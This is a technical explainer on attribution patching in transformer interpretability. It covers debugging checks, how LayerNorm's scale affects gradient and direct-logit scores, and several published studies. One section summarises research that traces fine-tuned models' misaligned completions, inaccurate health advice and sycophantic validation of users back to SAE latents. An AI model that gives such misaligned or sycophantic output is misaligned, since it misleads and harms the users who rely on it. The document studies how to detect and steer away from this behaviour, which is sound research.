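Many mistakes in this procedure don't raise an error. The best general check is to multiply one component's output by 0.99, rerun the model and see how much the metric falls. For a score of 0.5, the drop should be about 0.005. Removing the component is a less useful test of the code, because a mismatch could come from curvature rather than a bug.

Tools for inspecting activations often save detached copies, which have the right values but no link to the computation graph. If the code fills in missing gradients with zeros, every score will be zero, which is at least easy to notice. It is harder to notice a hook that detaches a layer's output and then puts it back into the forward pass. The logits stay the same, but the gradient can no longer flow back through that layer to earlier ones. Late components keep their correct scores, while early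 ones lose every path that runs through the detached layer. The 0.99 test catches this if we apply it to an early component as well as a late one. (Some researchers detach the LayerNorm scale on purpose, which also changes the scores.)

Another mistake is to use gradients with respect to parameters, which is what ordinary training code computes. For example, an attention layer's output bias in GPT-2 small has 768 entries, and its gradient is the sum of the activation gradients over all positions. If we multiply this gradient by a 14 × 768 activation, the library repeats it for each row without raising an error, so every position gets the summed gradient instead of its own. Checking that the activation and gradient have the same shape prevents this. We can still use weight gradients to check a head's scores. If we multiply every entry of the head's output matrix by its gradient and add up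 the products, the total should equal the head's score summed over all positions and prompts.

With a contrasting prompt, the tokens also have to line up. If one name is a single token and its replacement is two, every later position shifts by one, and the code subtracts activations that belong to different words. Zhang and Nanda avoid this by only swapping in words with the same number of tokens. Printing the two token lists side by side will reveal a mismatch. In the running example, the two prompts first differ at the tenth token. Later tokens can't affect earlier positions in a decoder-only model, so the difference in activations at the first nine positions must be zero, apart from rounding. If it isn't, padding or a missing start-of-text token has probably shifted one of the prompts. Seth and colleagues regard building well-formed pairs from ordinary datasets as the main practical obstacle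 to using these methods on new tasks, and CircuitKIT's pipeline includes a step for pairing, alignment and validation.

Low-precision arithmetic causes smaller errors. The bfloat16 format, common in large models, can only represent numbers between 16 and 32 in steps of 0.125, so the difference between two logits of about 20 may be off by as much as 0.125. Rounding also affects the subtraction in attribution patching. Near 100 the steps are 0.5, so if an activation entry changes by 0.2 between prompts, the computed change will be either 0 or 0.5. To check whether these errors matter, we can compute the scores for a few prompts in 32-bit precision and see whether the ranking changes. The 0.99 test always needs 32-bit precision because the drop it measures is so small.

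### Choosing layers for steering vectors

A steering vector is a direction added to the residual stream during text generation to make a behaviour more or less common. In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) used attribution patching to choose which layer to add it to. They studied three small models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its R1 model's long reasoning, and four behaviours: expressing uncertainty, testing examples, backtracking and recalling knowledge.

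Venhoff and colleagues used GPT-4o to label where each behaviour occurred in 500 reasoning chains. To get a candidate vector $u$ for each layer, they subtracted the average activation over the whole dataset from the average over the labelled passages, then rescaled the result to the length of the layer's mean activation. Adding $u$ changes the activation $a$ by $u$, so the estimated effect is $u \cdot \partial m / \partial a$. They averaged the absolute value of this estimate over all the labelled passages.

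The scores peaked in the middle layers. Venhoff and colleagues chose layer 12 of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model for all four behaviours. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, they chose layer 24 for recalling knowledge and layer 29 for the other three. They excluded some early Llama layers that also scored high, because the vectors there closely resembled the embeddings of particular tokens.

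They then added or subtracted the vectors at the chosen layers on 50 new tasks. Adding a vector generally made its behaviour more frequent, and subtracting it made the behaviour less frequent. This confirms that the vectors work at those layers, but they didn't test steering at other layers, so it doesn't show that the scores picked the best ones. The estimate is also doubtful because it assumes a small change, and a vector as long as the mean activation is not small. They name KL divergence as the metric but don't explain how they avoided the zero gradient at the unpatched run.

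*Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation* (2026) applies a similar approach to individual attention heads, ranking them to decide where to steer for refusal, sycophancy and verse style. It reports that a variant based on attribution patching performs equally well.

### Attributing misaligned completions

In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) at OpenAI looked for SAE latents that cause a model to misbehave. One of their models had learned during fine-tuning to give inaccurate health information, and had also become misaligned in other ways. Given the same prompt several times, it sometimes produced both acceptable and misaligned completions. They collected 35 pairs, each with one acceptable and one misaligned completion of the same prompt.

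For each latent direction $d_i$ and each prompt token $t$, they computed

$$\delta_{i,t} = -(g_t \cdot d_i)\,\bigl((a_t - \bar{a}) \cdot d_i\bigr) ,$$

where $a_t$ is the activation at a middle layer, $\bar{a}$ its average over a large set of prompts, and $g_t$ the gradient of the loss on the completion. This estimates how much the loss would rise if one replaced the activation along $d_i$ with its average value, so a positive score means that the latent makes the completion more likely. Measuring the effect directly would take a forward pass for each of roughly two million latents. They averaged the signed scores over the prompt's tokens, subtracted the score for the acceptable completion from the score for the misaligned one, and averaged over the pairs.

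Like the logit difference, this subtraction cancels out anything that affects both completions' losses equally. The prompt comes before both completions, so its activations are the same in both runs and only the gradients differ. Subtracting the scores is therefore equivalent to using the difference between the two losses as the metric.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing tested the 100 highest-scoring latents by subtracting each one's direction from the misaligned model's activations, or adding it to those of a separate, well-behaved model. GPT-5 graded the new completions. Many of the latents reduced misalignment when subtracted or produced it when added. For comparison, the researchers also tested the 100 latents whose activations differed most between the two models. Fewer of these could steer the models, and their effect was smaller on average. The test shows that attribution is a good way to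 find latents for steering, but it doesn't measure how accurate the estimated effect sizes are, because those estimates are for ablating latents on completions the model had already written.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing repeated the experiment with 148 pairs on a model that sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. The same latent ranked first in both experiments and had the largest steering effect of the latents they tested. Steering with it increased misaligned answers by 53% in the first experiment and inappropriate validation by 40% in the second. In ordinary text, it was most active on long, heated political arguments, and they call it the "provocative" feature.

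## Why do autograd gradients and the linear unembedding give different scores under a final LayerNorm?

*Direct logit attribution* scores components without computing a gradient. Each component's output is one term in the final residual stream, so we can pass that term alone through the final LayerNorm, with the scale fixed at its value from the original run, and then through the unembedding. Automatic differentiation (autograd) usually gives a different score, for two unrelated reasons. The autograd gradient at a component's output includes the paths through later layers, which direct logit attribution ignores, and the component's influence on the LayerNorm scale, which direct logit attribution holds fixed.

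### Direct logit attribution

For the Mary and John prompt, we run the model once and save the final LayerNorm scale and each component's output at the last token position. We center each output by subtracting the mean of its entries, divide by the saved scale, multiply by the LayerNorm weight $\gamma$, and take the dot product with $w_{\text{Mary}} - w_{\text{John}}$, which gives a score in logits. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) applies the same method to the embedding and to whole attention and MLP layers, using each token's own scale.

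If the metric is a single token's logit, a component that raises every logit by 5 gets a score of 5, even though it leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, therefore subtract the average unembedding vector over the whole vocabulary from the token's vector. For multiple-choice questions, *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) also considers subtracting the average over just the possible answers. The logit difference doesn't need this correction, because anything common to both tokens cancels.

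Direct logit attribution only follows the direct path, which stays at one token position. In the running example, a head's output at any of the first 13 positions has a direct score of zero, because only attention in a later layer can carry it to the last position. The same output may have a large autograd score. Even at the last position, a large direct effect doesn't guarantee a large total effect. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* patches 45 Chinchilla components chosen for their high direct effects, and finds that the top two have much smaller total effects.

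*Direct logit attribution* (Wendler, 2024) splits the logits into the unembedded output of a head and the unembedded output of everything after it, and calls these the direct and indirect effects. The second label is too broad, because later layers would write something even without the head. The head's indirect effect is only the change it causes in what they write.

### Four possible scores

The choice between direct and total effects is independent of the choice between freezing the scale and differentiating it, so there are four possible scores. To get each one, we multiply the component's output by one of these gradients and add up the products:

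| | Scale frozen | Scale differentiated |
|---|---|---|
| **Direct effect** | Stop the gradient through the final scale and take the gradient at the final residual stream. This gives direct logit attribution. | Take the ordinary gradient at the final residual stream. |
| **Total effect** | Stop the gradient through the final scale and take the gradient at the component's own output. | Take the ordinary gradient at the component's own output. This gives the usual input-times-gradient score. |

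In code, the options differ by very little:

```
x = final_residual[last]
s = std(x)                        # to freeze the scale: s = std(x).detach()
m = dot(w, gamma * (x - mean(x)) / s + beta)
g_direct = gradient(m, x)         # one vector, shared by all components
g_total[c] = gradient(m, act[c])  # separate for each component
```

Here `w` is the difference between the two unembedding vectors. The `detach` call makes the backward pass treat the scale as a constant but keeps its value, so the logits don't change.

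GPT-2 small also has a LayerNorm before each of its 12 attention layers and 12 MLP layers. These don't affect the direct scores, but the total-effect gradient passes through them, so "frozen scale" is ambiguous unless one specifies which scales. In the table, only the final LayerNorm's scale is frozen. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) detaches the scale in every LayerNorm.

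Changing one setting at a time can show why two scores disagree. The last MLP in GPT-2 is a convenient place to start because no attention or MLP layer comes after it. Its direct and total scores are therefore equal, so any gap between its autograd score and its direct logit attribution must come from the final LayerNorm's scale.

### The gradient of LayerNorm

Let $r$ be the final residual stream at the last position after subtracting its mean, and let $c_i$ be the output of component $i$, also with its mean subtracted. Then $r = \sum_i c_i$, provided that we count the embedding and any bias vectors as components. The scale is $s = |r|/\sqrt{d}$, if we ignore the tiny constant that implementations add. Let $u$ be the vector $\gamma \odot (w_{\text{Mary}} - w_{\text{John}})$ with its mean subtracted. Centring this vector changes nothing, because the entries of $r$ add up to zero. The logit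 difference is then

$$m = D_0 + b, \qquad D_0 = \frac{u \cdot r}{s}, \qquad b = (w_{\text{Mary}} - w_{\text{John}}) \cdot \beta .$$

The constant $b$ comes from the LayerNorm bias and doesn't depend on the prompt.

If we treat $s$ as a constant, the gradient of $m$ with respect to $r$ is $u/s$, and the score of component $i$ is

$$L_i = \frac{u \cdot c_i}{s} .$$

This is the linear score that direct logit attribution gives. If we differentiate $s$ as well, the quotient rule adds a second term. The gradient of $s$ is $r/(ds)$, so

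$$\nabla m = \frac{u}{s} - \frac{u \cdot r}{s^2}\,\frac{r}{ds} = \frac{u}{s} - D_0\,\frac{r}{|r|^2} ,$$

where the last step uses $ds^2 = |r|^2$. Taking the dot product with $c_i$ gives the autograd score on the direct path:

$$A_i = L_i - D_0\,\frac{c_i \cdot r}{|r|^2} .$$

The fraction in the second term measures how strongly the component affects the scale. If $(c_i \cdot r)/|r|^2$ is 0.2, making the component 1% larger makes the whole stream about 0.2% longer. LayerNorm divides by this larger length, which reduces every component's contribution, and therefore $D_0$, by about 0.2%. The linear score leaves out this reduction.

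Geometrically, the difference is a projection. We can write the derivative of the normalisation step as a matrix,

$$J = \frac{1}{s}\left(I - \frac{1}{d}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top - \frac{r r^\top}{|r|^2}\right) ,$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is the vector of all ones. *KiteNorm* (2026) proves that the bracket is an orthogonal projection. It deletes two directions, the all-ones direction and the direction of the stream itself, and leaves all perpendicular directions unchanged. For RMSNorm, which doesn't subtract the mean, only the stream's direction disappears. *Transforming Rank* (2026) shows that if one stops the gradient through an RMSNorm scale, the factor $1/s$ remains but the projection goes away.

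Nanda compares normalisation to moving a point in the plane onto a circle around the origin. If the point moves directly outwards, it still lands in the same place on the circle, but if it moves sideways, it lands somewhere else. The autograd gradient must therefore be perpendicular to $r$, which we can check:

$$r \cdot \nabla m = \frac{u \cdot r}{s} - D_0\,\frac{r \cdot r}{|r|^2} = D_0 - D_0 = 0 .$$

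### Why the autograd scores add up to zero

Since the centred outputs add up to $r$, the two kinds of direct score have different totals:

$$\sum_i L_i = D_0 = m - b, \qquad \sum_i A_i = r \cdot \nabla m = 0 .$$

The linear scores add up to the logit difference minus the bias term. On Nanda's prompt, the logit difference is about 3 and the bias favours "John" by about 1, so the linear scores should add up to about 4. The autograd scores on the direct path add up to zero however large the logit difference is.

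The gradient correctly gives a total of zero. If we turn every component down by 1%, the stream becomes 1% shorter without changing direction, and LayerNorm restores its length, so the logits don't change. But because the autograd scores sum to zero, they can't serve as a breakdown of the logit difference. The total is zero only for direct scores, since total-effect scores also count the paths between components.

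Ali and colleagues prove the same result for gradients times inputs at any LayerNorm, including the small constant $\epsilon$. The sum of the scores going into the normalisation is $\epsilon/(\epsilon + s^2)$ times the sum coming out, where $s^2$ is the variance of the stream. With $\epsilon = 0.00001$ and a variance of 1, the fraction is about 0.001%. They call this a "relevance collapse" and freeze the scale to avoid it, because they require an explanation's scores to add up to the model's output. That requirement is reasonable for dividing up an output, but scores that satisfy it can still be wrong about the effect of removing a component.

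It is also helpful to rewrite the autograd score in terms of shares. Let $q_i = L_i/D_0$ be the component's share of the logit difference, and $p_i = (c_i \cdot r)/|r|^2$ its share of the stream's squared length. Both sets of shares add up to 1, though individual shares can be negative. Then

$$A_i = D_0\,(q_i - p_i) .$$

So if $D_0$ is positive, a component gets a positive autograd score only if its share of the logit difference is larger than its share of the stream's squared length. Suppose $D_0 = 4$ and a component supplies 10% of it, giving it a linear score of 0.4. If the component accounts for 2% of the squared length, its autograd score is 0.32. If it accounts for 25%, its autograd score is −0.6, even though its output points towards "Mary".

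In *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) call this a "zero-sum dynamic" and argue that ordinary gradients underestimate important components because they include the compensation by LayerNorm. They therefore freeze the scale. This makes sense for measuring what a component contributes before the compensation. But an estimate of the effect of removing a component should include the compensation, because it happens when we remove the component. Differentiating the scale can also make scores larger in magnitude. For example, a component with a linear score of zero gets an autograd score of $-D_0\,p_i$, which can be large.

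### An example in two dimensions

Suppose a model with RMSNorm has two entries in its residual stream, one component writes $(3, 0)$, and another writes $(0, 4)$. Let $u = (1, 0)$, so the metric depends only on the first entry of the normalised stream. The stream is $r = (3, 4)$ with length 5, so the scale is $5/\sqrt{2} = 3.536$ and $D_0 = 3/3.536 = 0.849$.

The linear scores are $3/3.536 = 0.849$ and 0. To get the autograd scores, we subtract $0.849 \times 9/25$ from the first linear score and $0.849 \times 16/25$ from the second, where the fractions are the components' shares of the squared length. To get the true effects, we remove each component and recompute the scale. Without the first component, the stream is $(0, 4)$ and the metric is 0. Without the second, the stream is $(3, 0)$, the scale falls to 2.121, and the metric rises to 1.414.

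| Component | Linear score | Autograd score | True effect of removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(3, 0)$ | 0.849 | 0.543 | 0.849 |
| $(0, 4)$ | 0 | −0.543 | −0.566 |

The effect is the original metric minus the metric after removing the component, so a negative effect means removal raises the metric. The linear score is exact for the first component but does not capture the second component's effect at all. The autograd score is 36% too low for the first component and 4% off for the second.

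An exact formula explains this pattern. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, define a component's direct effect as the change in the logits when one subtracts its output from the final residual stream and applies the final LayerNorm again. If $s'$ is the new scale, this effect on the metric is

$$E_i = L_i + (D_0 - L_i)\left(1 - \frac{s}{s'}\right) .$$

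The other components contribute $D_0 - L_i$ in total, so the linear score is exact if removing the component leaves the scale unchanged or if that total is zero. In the example, the second component contributes nothing to the metric, so the first component's linear score is exact even though removing it changes the scale. When we remove the second component, the ratio $s/s'$ is $5/3$, and the first component's contribution grows by two thirds. Across the heads of GPT-2 small, Baroni and colleagues find that the linear score differs from the direct effect by, on average, about half the size of the average effect.

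The autograd score is accurate for any small enough change. If we multiply the first component by 0.99 instead of removing it, the metric falls by 0.0055. The autograd score predicts 0.0054 and the linear score predicts 0.0085. The linear score is the exact effect of removing the component from a modified model whose scale can't change, not a first-order approximation to the effect of removing it from the original model. Wendler leaves LayerNorm out of his formula on the grounds that a first-order approximation of it works well, but that approximation includes the projection, so it leads to $A_i$ rather than $L_i$.

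We can extend the example to include a later layer. Suppose that head A writes $(4, 0)$ and a later component B writes $(-1, 4)$, where the $-1$ is a response to A, equal to minus a quarter of A's first entry, and the 4 is constant. The stream is still $(3, 4)$. Head A now has four different scores:

| Effect of head A | Scale frozen | Scale differentiated | True effect of removal |
|---|---|---|---|
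| Direct | 1.131 | 0.724 | 1.192 |
| Total | 0.849 | 0.543 | 0.849 |

LayerNorm accounts for only part of the 0.588 gap between direct logit attribution (1.131) and the usual autograd score (0.543). Freezing the LayerNorm scale raises the autograd score to 0.849. The remaining 0.283 comes from B's response, which the direct score leaves out.

### When the ranking changes

Two components swap ranks if the one with the higher linear score also has the larger scale correction, and the difference in their corrections is larger than the difference in their linear scores. With $D_0 = 4$, suppose an MLP has a linear score of 0.8 and a 20% share of the squared length, while a head has a linear score of 0.6 and a 2% share. The MLP's autograd score is $0.8 - 4 \times 0.20 = 0$ and the head's is $0.6 - 4 \times 0.02 = 0.52$, so the head now ranks higher.

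This can only happen if at least one of the components has a substantial projection on $r$. Nanda expects the problem to be minor for small pieces of the stream, because two unrelated vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. Components that write large vectors, such as some MLP layers, are more likely to move in the ranking. If a component partly cancels what others have written, its projection on $r$ can be negative. When it is, removing a small part of the component makes the stream longer, and if $D_0$ is positive, the component's autograd score is higher than its linear score.

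The correction is also proportional to $D_0$, the value of the metric without the constant bias. If the two names have equal logits apart from that bias, then $D_0 = 0$ and the two scores are equal for every component. The correction changes sign when "John" has the higher logit.

The scores can differ even though measurements suggest that differentiating through LayerNorm barely changes the gradient's direction. In *Observable Propagation*, Dunefsky and Cohan (2023) computed directions that influence a model's output, once by differentiating LayerNorm and once by ignoring it. The cosine similarity between the two versions was at least 0.998, an angle of at most 3.6 degrees. They also prove a bound on the average angle for a random metric direction with normally distributed entries. By this bound, the average angle is less than 4.2 degrees for a vector with 768 entries, as in GPT-2 small.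 They acknowledge that real metric directions may not follow this distribution.

But a small change in the gradient's direction can have a large effect on some scores. If $u$ is at 86.4 degrees to the residual stream, differentiating the scale rotates the gradient by only 3.6 degrees, but the gradient is then exactly perpendicular to the stream, so the score of the whole stream falls from $D_0$ to zero. $D_0$ can be large even when $u$ and $r$ are nearly perpendicular, because the normalised stream is a long vector, with length $\sqrt{768}$, or about 28, in GPT-2 small. So the high cosine similarity shows that the choice makes little difference for an output in a typical direction, but it doesn't show this for an output that lies largely along the stream.

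With a contrasting prompt as the baseline, we replace $c_i$ in both formulas with the change in the component's output, so anything a head writes on both prompts cancels in the scale correction too. The correction may still matter if we replace the whole stream. Suppose the streams on the two prompts have equal lengths, opposite values of $D_0$, and a cosine similarity of 0.6. The true change in the metric is $-2D_0$, while the gradient predicts $-1.6D_0$, or 80% of it. Nanda had expected attribution patching of the residual stream to work almost perfectly near the last layer, and he attributes its failure there to LayerNorm. But under these assumptions, the final scale alone would cause a large error only if the two streams pointed in very different directions.

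### Components that write towards neither token

A component can have a nonzero autograd score even if its output has no direct effect on either name's logit at a fixed scale. One possible reason is that later layers use its output, and the total-effect score includes that indirect effect even when the scale is fixed.

The other reason is the scale. The component $(0, 4)$ in the example adds nothing along the metric's direction, but it makes the stream longer and so weakens the contribution of $(3, 0)$. Its true effect is therefore negative, although its linear score is zero. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) describes some neurons in real language models that seem to work mainly this way. To tell the two reasons apart, we can take the gradient at the final residual stream, which excludes the later layers, and see whether the score becomes zero when we freeze the scale.

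The scale can even reverse the sign of a component's effect. Removing a head that writes towards "Mary" takes away its contribution but may also shorten the stream, which enlarges all the other contributions. From the exact formula, with $D_0$ positive, the logit difference rises if the scale falls by a larger proportion than the head's share of $D_0$. When $D_0 = 4$ and the head's linear score is 0.1, a fall of more than 2.5% is enough. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports such reversals for a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, a small open model. Zero-ablating this head sometimes raised the logit difference even though its direct effect, computed with a frozen scale, was positive, and only a change in the final scale could have caused this.

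### Leaving out the scale, the mean or the weights

Some researchers apply the unembedding directly to a component's output, without any LayerNorm. For example, in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023) write each logit as the dot product of the final residual stream with the token's unembedding vector, then split the product into a sum over layers and input tokens. How much accuracy is lost depends on which part of LayerNorm is left out.

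Within one prompt, leaving out the scale multiplies every score by the same number, so the ranking and ratios stay the same, but the scores are no longer in logits. In the two-dimensional example, the first component would score 3 instead of 0.849.

The weight $\gamma$ matters more, because it stretches some entries of the residual stream and shrinks others. Suppose a model with a final RMSNorm has a two-entry residual stream, $\gamma = (2, 0.1)$, and a difference of $(1, 1)$ between the two unembedding vectors. If a component writes $(1, -2)$, the linear unembedding without $\gamma$ gives $1 - 2 = -1$, which has the wrong sign. The correct value before dividing by the scale is $2 - 0.2 = 1.8$.

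Whether the code has to multiply by $\gamma$ depends on how it loads the model. As Baroni and colleagues point out, one can fold the LayerNorm weight, bias and mean subtraction into the neighbouring layers without changing what the model computes. TransformerLens, Nanda's interpretability library, has an option for this. After folding, the unembedding already contains $\gamma$, so multiplying by it again would count it twice. A simple test is whether all the linear scores and the bias term add up to the model's actual logit difference, apart from rounding.

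Forgetting to subtract the mean also causes errors. If a component adds 5 to every entry of the stream, LayerNorm removes its output, so it has no effect on the logits. But without centring, its score is 5 times the sum of the entries of $\gamma \odot (w_{\text{Mary}} - w_{\text{John}})$, divided by the scale, and this score is generally not zero. RMSNorm doesn't subtract the mean, so centring the outputs would be a mistake in models that use it.

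Freezing LayerNorm can cause a similar error. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) distinguishes a "scale freeze", which fixes only the scale, from a "full freeze", which also fixes the mean at its original value. Mean subtraction is already linear, so we don't need to freeze the mean for the scores to add up. If we freeze it anyway, removing the component that adds 5 everywhere no longer changes the mean that LayerNorm subtracts, so the component appears to have an effect. The choice made little difference to the paper's results on GPT-2 small. Its method for finding backup heads, which take over when researchers remove the name movers, scored 0.983 with a scale freeze and 0.978 with a full freeze, where 1 is perfect.

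The missing scale is also a problem when we average across prompts, because each prompt has its own scale. Suppose the scale is 30 on one prompt and 10 on another. Without dividing by it, head A scores 60 and 0 on the two prompts, and head B scores 0 and 40. Head A has the higher average, 30 against 20. In logits, however, A contributes 2 and 0, while B contributes 0 and 4, so B's average is twice A's. We therefore need to divide each prompt's scores by that prompt's scale before averaging.

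The linear unembedding can still give qualitatively correct results on a narrow task. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) uses it to study how GPT-2 small completes a span of years with a later year, then repeats the analysis by patching only the direct paths to the logits, with LayerNorm in place. For the neurons it examined, the results differed only in magnitude. The prompts all followed much the same template, so their LayerNorm scales were probably similar. This makes the result weaker evidence for comparisons between very different texts.

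## How large is the LayerNorm discrepancy in practice, and when should the scale be frozen?

The formulas for the frozen and differentiated scale show how the scores differ, but the size of the difference depends on the model. Baroni and colleagues measured the error of the frozen-scale score on every attention head of GPT-2 small, then repeated the measurement on a copy of the model from which they had removed LayerNorm.

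### Taking LayerNorm out of GPT-2

LayerNorm's mean subtraction, weight and bias are linear, so only the division by the scale has to be removed. Baroni and colleagues replaced the scale with a constant, its average over the tokens in a batch. Replacing every scale at once ruins the model, so they removed one LayerNorm at a time while fine-tuning on OpenWebText, a public recreation of GPT-2's training data. They treated the LayerNorm before each attention layer as two, one for the queries and keys and one for the values, for a total of 37 removals in GPT-2 small. The removals ran from step 20 to step 104, and fine-tuning continued to step 300. An extra loss term penalised differences in scale between token positions. As a control, they fine-tuned another copy for the same number of steps with LayerNorm left in.

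The models without LayerNorm are slightly worse at predicting text. Baroni and colleagues tested them on text from the Pile, after filtering out sequences with tokens that never occur in OpenWebText. The loss rose from 2.79 to 2.88 for GPT-2 small and from 2.37 to 2.40 for GPT-2 XL, and longer fine-tuning didn't close the gap. On unfiltered text, the average loss of GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm rose to 130 because of three samples, which contained tokens or combinations of tokens missing from the fine-tuning data.

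Baroni and colleagues first concluded that LayerNorm "cannot play a substantial role in language modeling". The ICLR version, *Small Transformers Don’t Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2026), claims only that the models tested can perform comparably without it. The experiment supports this weaker claim better, because a model that can learn to do without LayerNorm may still have been using it before. In their conference slides, they list as an open question whether the method works beyond GPT-2 XL.

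*Gated Removal of Normalization in Transformers Enables Stable Training and Efficient Inference* (2026) describes a simpler procedure that phases out the normalisation layers together. By default, it keeps the final one, the layer that makes direct logit attribution inexact.

### An error of about half

Baroni and colleagues used 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens from the filtered Pile. At each position, they computed every head's direct logit attribution to the correct next token with the scale frozen, and its exact direct effect with the scale recalculated without the head. Their error measure is the average absolute difference between the two, divided by the average absolute direct effect.

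| GPT-2 small | Loss on filtered text | Error of direct logit attribution | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.79 | 49.07% | 29.92–66.10% |
| Fine-tuned with LayerNorm | 2.81 | 57.85% | 38.52–74.52% |
| Fine-tuned without LayerNorm | 2.88 | 0% | 0–0% |

The error in the last row must be zero, because the two calculations are identical when the scale can't change. Getting zero confirms that the code is right and that the final scale accounts for the whole error in the other two models. The control shows that fine-tuning alone doesn't reduce the error. Its error is higher than the original model's, but the intervals overlap so much that the difference may be chance.

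The 49% error is calculated over all heads together, so an individual head's score can be off by much more or less than half. Suppose two heads have direct effects of 1 and 0.1, and both scores are off by 0.2. The error is then $0.4/1.1$, or 36%, but the first score is off by 20% of its head's effect and the second by 200%. Heads with small direct effects could have very inaccurate scores without adding much to the total error.

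The figure may also be too high for logit differences, because Baroni and colleagues measured the logit of a single token. When removing a head changes the scale, the contributions of all the other components grow or shrink by the same percentage. Suppose the other components contribute −80 to the logit of "Mary" and −84 to the logit of "John", and removing the head shrinks the scale by 1%. Mary's logit then changes by a further −0.81 and John's by −0.85, so the frozen-scale score is off by 0.81 for Mary's logit but only 0.04 for the difference between the two logits. Subtracting the average unembedding vector first would remove much of the shift that all tokens share.

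### Would differentiating the scale do better?

Baroni and colleagues compared only the frozen-scale score with the exact direct effect. There seems to be no published test of how closely the differentiated-scale score matches that effect on real heads, but we can work out what to expect for a component that is small compared with the residual stream.

Suppose the logit difference without the bias is 4 and a head's frozen-scale score is 0.2. The head's output is perpendicular to the rest of the stream and accounts for 5% of the stream's squared length. Differentiating the scale gives a score of $0.2 - 4 \times 0.05 = 0$. The exact direct effect is 0.10, so the two scores are off by about the same amount in opposite directions. The differentiated score overcorrects because reducing the head's output by 1% reduces the output's squared length by about 2%. Extrapolating that to 100% subtracts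 twice the squared length that the head added.

The result changes if the head's output points partly in the same direction as the rest of the stream. Suppose its own squared length is only 1% of the stream's, but the overlap brings its share up to 5%. The score is still 0.2 with the scale frozen and 0 when differentiating through it, but the exact effect is now 0.02, so differentiating is much more accurate. For small components with small frozen-scale scores, differentiating is generally more accurate when the output overlaps positively with the rest of the stream, and freezing is more accurate when the overlap is mildly negative.

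For direct effects, we can compute the exact value instead of choosing between the approximations. This requires only the saved head output and final residual stream, so it takes far less compute than another forward pass. The choice of approximation matters more for total effects, because computing them exactly requires rerunning the later layers.

### Attribution patching without LayerNorm

Total effects also involve the LayerNorms inside the network. Nanda called LayerNorm "a particularly thorny non-linearity" and partly blamed it for attribution patching's poor results on whole residual streams.

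Baroni and colleagues tested this on 480 IOI prompts with varying names, places and objects. They paired each prompt with versions that had the names in every other order, keeping token positions aligned. They patched the residual stream at each position before each of GPT-2 small's 12 layers, and compared the change in the normalised logit difference with the gradient estimate. If LayerNorm were the main problem, the estimates should have been much better in the model without it.

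Removing LayerNorm did not clearly change the errors in either direction. For each layer, Baroni and colleagues summed the absolute errors over all positions in the fine-tuned control and subtracted the same total for the model without LayerNorm, so a positive result would mean that removing LayerNorm helped. The average over the 12 layers was −0.026, with a standard deviation of 0.082, which puts it only about one standard error below zero. Baroni and colleagues conclude that the errors probably come from other nonlinearities.

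Nanda argues that a linear estimate leaves out interactions between the many features that a whole residual stream carries at once. He also found that attribution patching works badly for the first MLP layer, which in GPT-2 small acts largely as an extension of the token embedding. Because there are only about 50,000 possible tokens, he doubts that the points between two token embeddings are meaningful inputs to the model.

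But the test doesn't show that LayerNorm is harmless in general. It covers one small model and one task, and it patches only the residual stream, where the estimates are known to be worst. Other nonlinearities may cause errors there that are large enough to hide an improvement that would be visible for individual heads. Baroni and colleagues also made all their patches before the final layer, so every patch still passed through at least one attention layer and one MLP. For a patch after the final layer, the estimate for the logit difference would be exact in the model without LayerNorm, because only linear steps remain.

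The model without LayerNorm differs from the original in other ways. For example, in the original GPT-2 Medium, the residual stream at the first token grows to a length of about 3,600, several times its length at other tokens. Without LayerNorm, it stays between about 300 and 500. Fine-tuning may also have changed the model's other nonlinearities, so we can't determine from this experiment exactly how much of the original model's error came from LayerNorm.

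### Neurons that work through the scale

*Confidence neurons*, also called entropy neurons, are the clearest examples of what a frozen scale leaves out. These neurons in the last MLP layer have large output weights but hardly change any logit directly. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* explains that they act through the LayerNorm scale. In GPT-2 small, about a dozen directions in the 768-dimensional residual stream have almost no direct effect on any logit, and confidence neurons write almost entirely in these directions. Their output increases the norm of the residual stream, so LayerNorm divides everything by a larger scale and the logits move closer together.

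If a neuron raises the scale by 10%, a logit difference of 4 falls to 3.64, ignoring the bias. "Mary" is then about 38 times as probable as "John", down from 55 times. The ranking stays the same, but the model is less confident. On repeated text, where models tend to predict the next token with high confidence, these neurons reduce the loss when a confident prediction is wrong.

To measure this, the researchers replaced each neuron's activation with its average, once with the final LayerNorm scale free to change and once with it fixed. They tested six confidence neurons and 100 random neurons from the last layer on 25,600 tokens of web text. Fixing the scale did not significantly change the effect on the loss for the random neurons, but it made a large difference for the confidence neurons, in some cases leaving only a small fraction of the effect. The paper calls the effect at a fixed scale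 the "direct effect", whereas Baroni and colleagues use that term for the effect with the scale recomputed.

The result for random neurons is compatible with the 49% error for heads, because a single neuron usually writes much less to the residual stream than a head does, and replacing its activation with an average is a smaller change than removing it. Also, a shift that all logits share changes the logit of the correct token but not the loss.

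Baroni and colleagues ablated the top three neurons of the same kind together in GPT-2 Medium. In the original model, this lowered the entropy of the output, a measure of its uncertainty, by more than 3%, but changed the loss by only 0.1%. In the model without LayerNorm, the same neurons still had large weights pointing in the same sort of directions, but ablating them changed neither the entropy nor the loss. The effect was weaker in the fine-tuned control, but it disappeared only when the scale was constant. So a frozen-scale score close to zero is right for these neurons in the model without LayerNorm and wrong in the original.

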